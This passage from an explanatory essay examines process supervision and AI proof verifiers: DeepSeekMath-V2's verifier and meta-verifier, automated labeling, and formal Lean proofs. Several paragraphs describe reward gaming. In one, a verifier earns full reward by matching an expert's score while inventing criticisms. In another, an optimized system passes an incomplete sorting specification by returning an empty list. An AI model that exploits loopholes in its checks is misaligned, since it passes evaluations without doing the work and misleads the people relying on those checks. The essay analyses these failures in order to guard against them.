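The definition of the outcome matters even more for process supervision. Checking a final answer doesn't measure whether the steps are sound. In the earlier face mask problem, the solution containing "there are 2 days in a day" earns full marks, so a learner that infers step scores from such marks gets no signal to score that line below a sensible one. The theorem therefore supports dropping step labels when the outcome covers everything developers care about. It doesn't provide a way to detect reasoning that people would reject when the final answer is right.

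Jia and colleagues also prove that an automatic step reward leads to the best possible behavior if it is the change in the chance of success that the step brings about, whichever model writes the sampled completions. If the reward is the chance of success after the step, as in *Math-Shepherd*, it may not. For example, a pointless step on an easy problem might leave the chance of success unchanged at 95%. Its label would be 0 under the first rule and 0.95 under the second.

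### A verifier that must justify its criticisms

Answer keys don't help when a problem asks for a proof, so DeepSeek returned to trained judges ten months after R1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists the proof's problems and gives it a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

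Experts first scored a sample of AI-written proofs for problems from a collection of 17,503. The verifier then trained on their scores, with the reward

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that its answer followed the required format. This reward has a loophole, because it covers only the score. Suppose an expert gives the earlier proof about multiples of 3 a score of 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5 but complains about the algebra, which is correct, earns the full reward.

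To close the loophole, experts also scored the verifier's written criticisms, judging whether the problems were real and justified the verifier's score for the proof. The researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on these judgments and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. However, these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward, so part of the increase could come from criticisms that it rates too highly.

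The verifier next served as the reward model for a proof-writing model, which had to write a proof and then assess it. The proof-writing model's reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. A worthless proof could earn 0.24 if the model accurately rated it as worthless, but nothing if the model rated it as perfect. This reward encouraged the model to find and fix its own mistakes before finishing.

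As the proofs improved, experts needed more time to find their errors, so Shao and colleagues automated the labeling:

1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem, several times over, and confirms it if most of the checks agree.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a score of 1.
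5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that spot checks agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure.

Repeating the analysis makes the procedure good at finding errors that the verifier detects only some of the time. If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting an error in one analysis, all 64 analyses will miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, every proof with only that kind of error gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained to give such proofs a perfect score. The procedure therefore needs people to look, at least occasionally, for errors that all the analyses missed.

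Experts graded the system's best final proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the Putnam, a competition for university students, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human participant. Every proof that solved its problem completely had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. This is strong evidence that a verifier trained on expert judgment can improve proofs well beyond the ones experts scored for its training. It doesn't show how well the method would work in a field without experts who largely agree on what a good argument is.

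### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can judge steps entirely without people. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program checks every line, which avoids the mistakes people make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone.

For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann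 Hypothesis*, 2026).

People could not have judged this proof step by step. One person would need about 70 years of full-time work to read it once at 30 seconds a line, the time OpenAI allowed for a step in PRM800K. Even a tiny false-alarm rate would have produced thousands of mistaken objections.

Formal checking also settles the disagreement over where the proof about multiples of 3 goes wrong. Lean would not accept the move to n = 3k + 1 until the writer had dealt with numbers of the form 3k + 2. A Lean proof must state every assumption, including those experts would supply without noticing, like the one Axiom Math's system flagged in Aumann's theorem.

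People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose somebody states the earlier fraction problem in Lean using only whole numbers. Lean's whole-number division discards the remainder, so 2/5 and 7/14 both equal 0. Lean would then accept 7, the wrong answer, as a solution to x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Every step of the proof would be valid, even though the statement it proved was not the one intended.

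People can feasibly check the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It takes only a few lines, though it relies on definitions in Lean's library, such as that of the zeta function, which must also be right. Many mathematicians know exactly what the conjecture says, and they can take their time reading those lines and definitions. People must also make sure that the proof adds no assumptions and trust the program that checks it. None of this requires understanding the 17 million lines, so formal checking doesn't fulfill one of the original hopes for process supervision, that people would be able to follow the reasoning they approve.

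Grayzel expected that most proofs would still be graded in ordinary language until formal tools covered more research mathematics. The November proof shows that those tools can already handle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Fields outside mathematics face a different obstacle than limited coverage.

Software is an intermediate case, because people can state formally what a program should do, but they easily leave something out. If they require only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. They also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A system optimized to pass the check will find such omissions, much as Ought feared that systems would exploit any incomplete measure of outcomes.

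For the traffic forecast, a computer could confirm the average fall in the comparable cities and that the list of cities follows a stated rule. But it could not derive from definitions alone that those cities resemble this one, or how far a shortage of buses should lower the estimate. Somebody could write both claims into Lean as assumptions and validly derive the final probability from them, but the labeler would still have to judge the assumptions, which were the hard part of the forecast.
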